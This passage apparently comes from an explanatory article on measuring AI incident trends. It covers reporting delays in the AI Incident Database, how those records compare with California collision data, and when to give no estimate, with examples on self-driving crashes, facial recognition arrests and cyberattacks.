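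Abraham and colleagues did this for two kinds of incident in the AIID. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay in reaching the database was one day, and 97.7% of those on record were added within four months. The researchers corrected the last four months of data, raising the count for the most recent month by up to five times. The 97.7% covers only deepfakes that somebody eventually reported, so it doesn't measure how many people never report one.

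For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, and the researchers corrected the counts for the last six months. They then compared the AIID's monthly counts with those from California's mandatory collision reports and still found little relationship. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

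The researchers also sorted the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

Late reporting therefore cannot be the main reason why the AIID differs from the collision record. Nowcasting accounts for incidents that will be added to the database later, and most of California's collisions were never going to be added. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the statistics needed to be combined with industry knowledge. By reading the reports, they could identify when Waymo and Cruise started operating in California and when Cruise stopped, which the monthly counts did not show. McGregor, who worked on the study, told the May workshop that nowcasting AI incidents was possible but "also super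 hard".

### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues prefer a direct count from an authority, then an estimate that combines partial sources, then a range from experts. They advise giving no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree. They also advise against reading a trend from an incident database when either period being compared has fewer than three incidents that fully match the question.

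US carmakers and operators reported 537 self-driving car crashes that caused injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage estimates are partly guesswork, but they would have to be very wrong for the crash rate to have risen.

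The number of wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches can't be estimated reliably. The ACLU had documented 10 cases by the end of 2024, but the true number could be close to that or far higher. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether such arrests were becoming more common.

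They also gave no trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Verizon's count of breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most of the sector's breaches, Verizon did not know how big the company was, so the fall could easily reflect missing size data rather than fewer breaches. Nobody knew how many attacks had failed, either.

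The same rule applies to the death in Chakan, which had been quiet for about five and three-quarter years by December 2026. If 2% of such incidents ever resurface, with a median delay of one year, the chance that this one still will is about 0.04%. If half resurface, with a median delay of ten years, the chance is about 40%, roughly a thousand times as high. Without measurements of similar cases, it is hard to rule out either set of assumptions. By Mengesha and colleagues' standard, nobody should estimate the chance yet.

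Researchers could narrow the range with a modest study. They could pick 100 single-report incidents from 2021 at random, without knowing how they ended, and search court records, regulators' records and local press for later developments. If they found none, the share of such incidents with a findable outcome would probably be below 3%. If they found developments in 30 of them, many of the AIID's records with no follow-up would be out of date.
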